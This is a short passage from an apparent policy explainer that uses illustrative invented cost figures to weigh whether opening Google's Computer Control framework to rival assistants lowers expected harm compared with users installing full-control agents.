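Whether opening Computer Control reduces harm depends on what people would otherwise use. Suppose 100 people want a rival assistant, and use the earlier invented figures of $4,000 a year for full control and $400 for a scoped grant. If Google opens the framework and all 100 use the scoped version, the expected harm is $40,000. If Google keeps it closed, the result depends on how many install an agent with full control instead:

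- if five do, 5 × $4,000 = $20,000
- if twenty do, 20 × $4,000 = $80,000

The break-even point is ten people. In general, opening the framework reduces total harm if the share of people who would otherwise choose full control is larger than *r*, which is 0.1 here. This assumes that the rival resists attacks equally well in both versions and that everyone who would have chosen full control accepts the narrower version. There are no published figures for that share.
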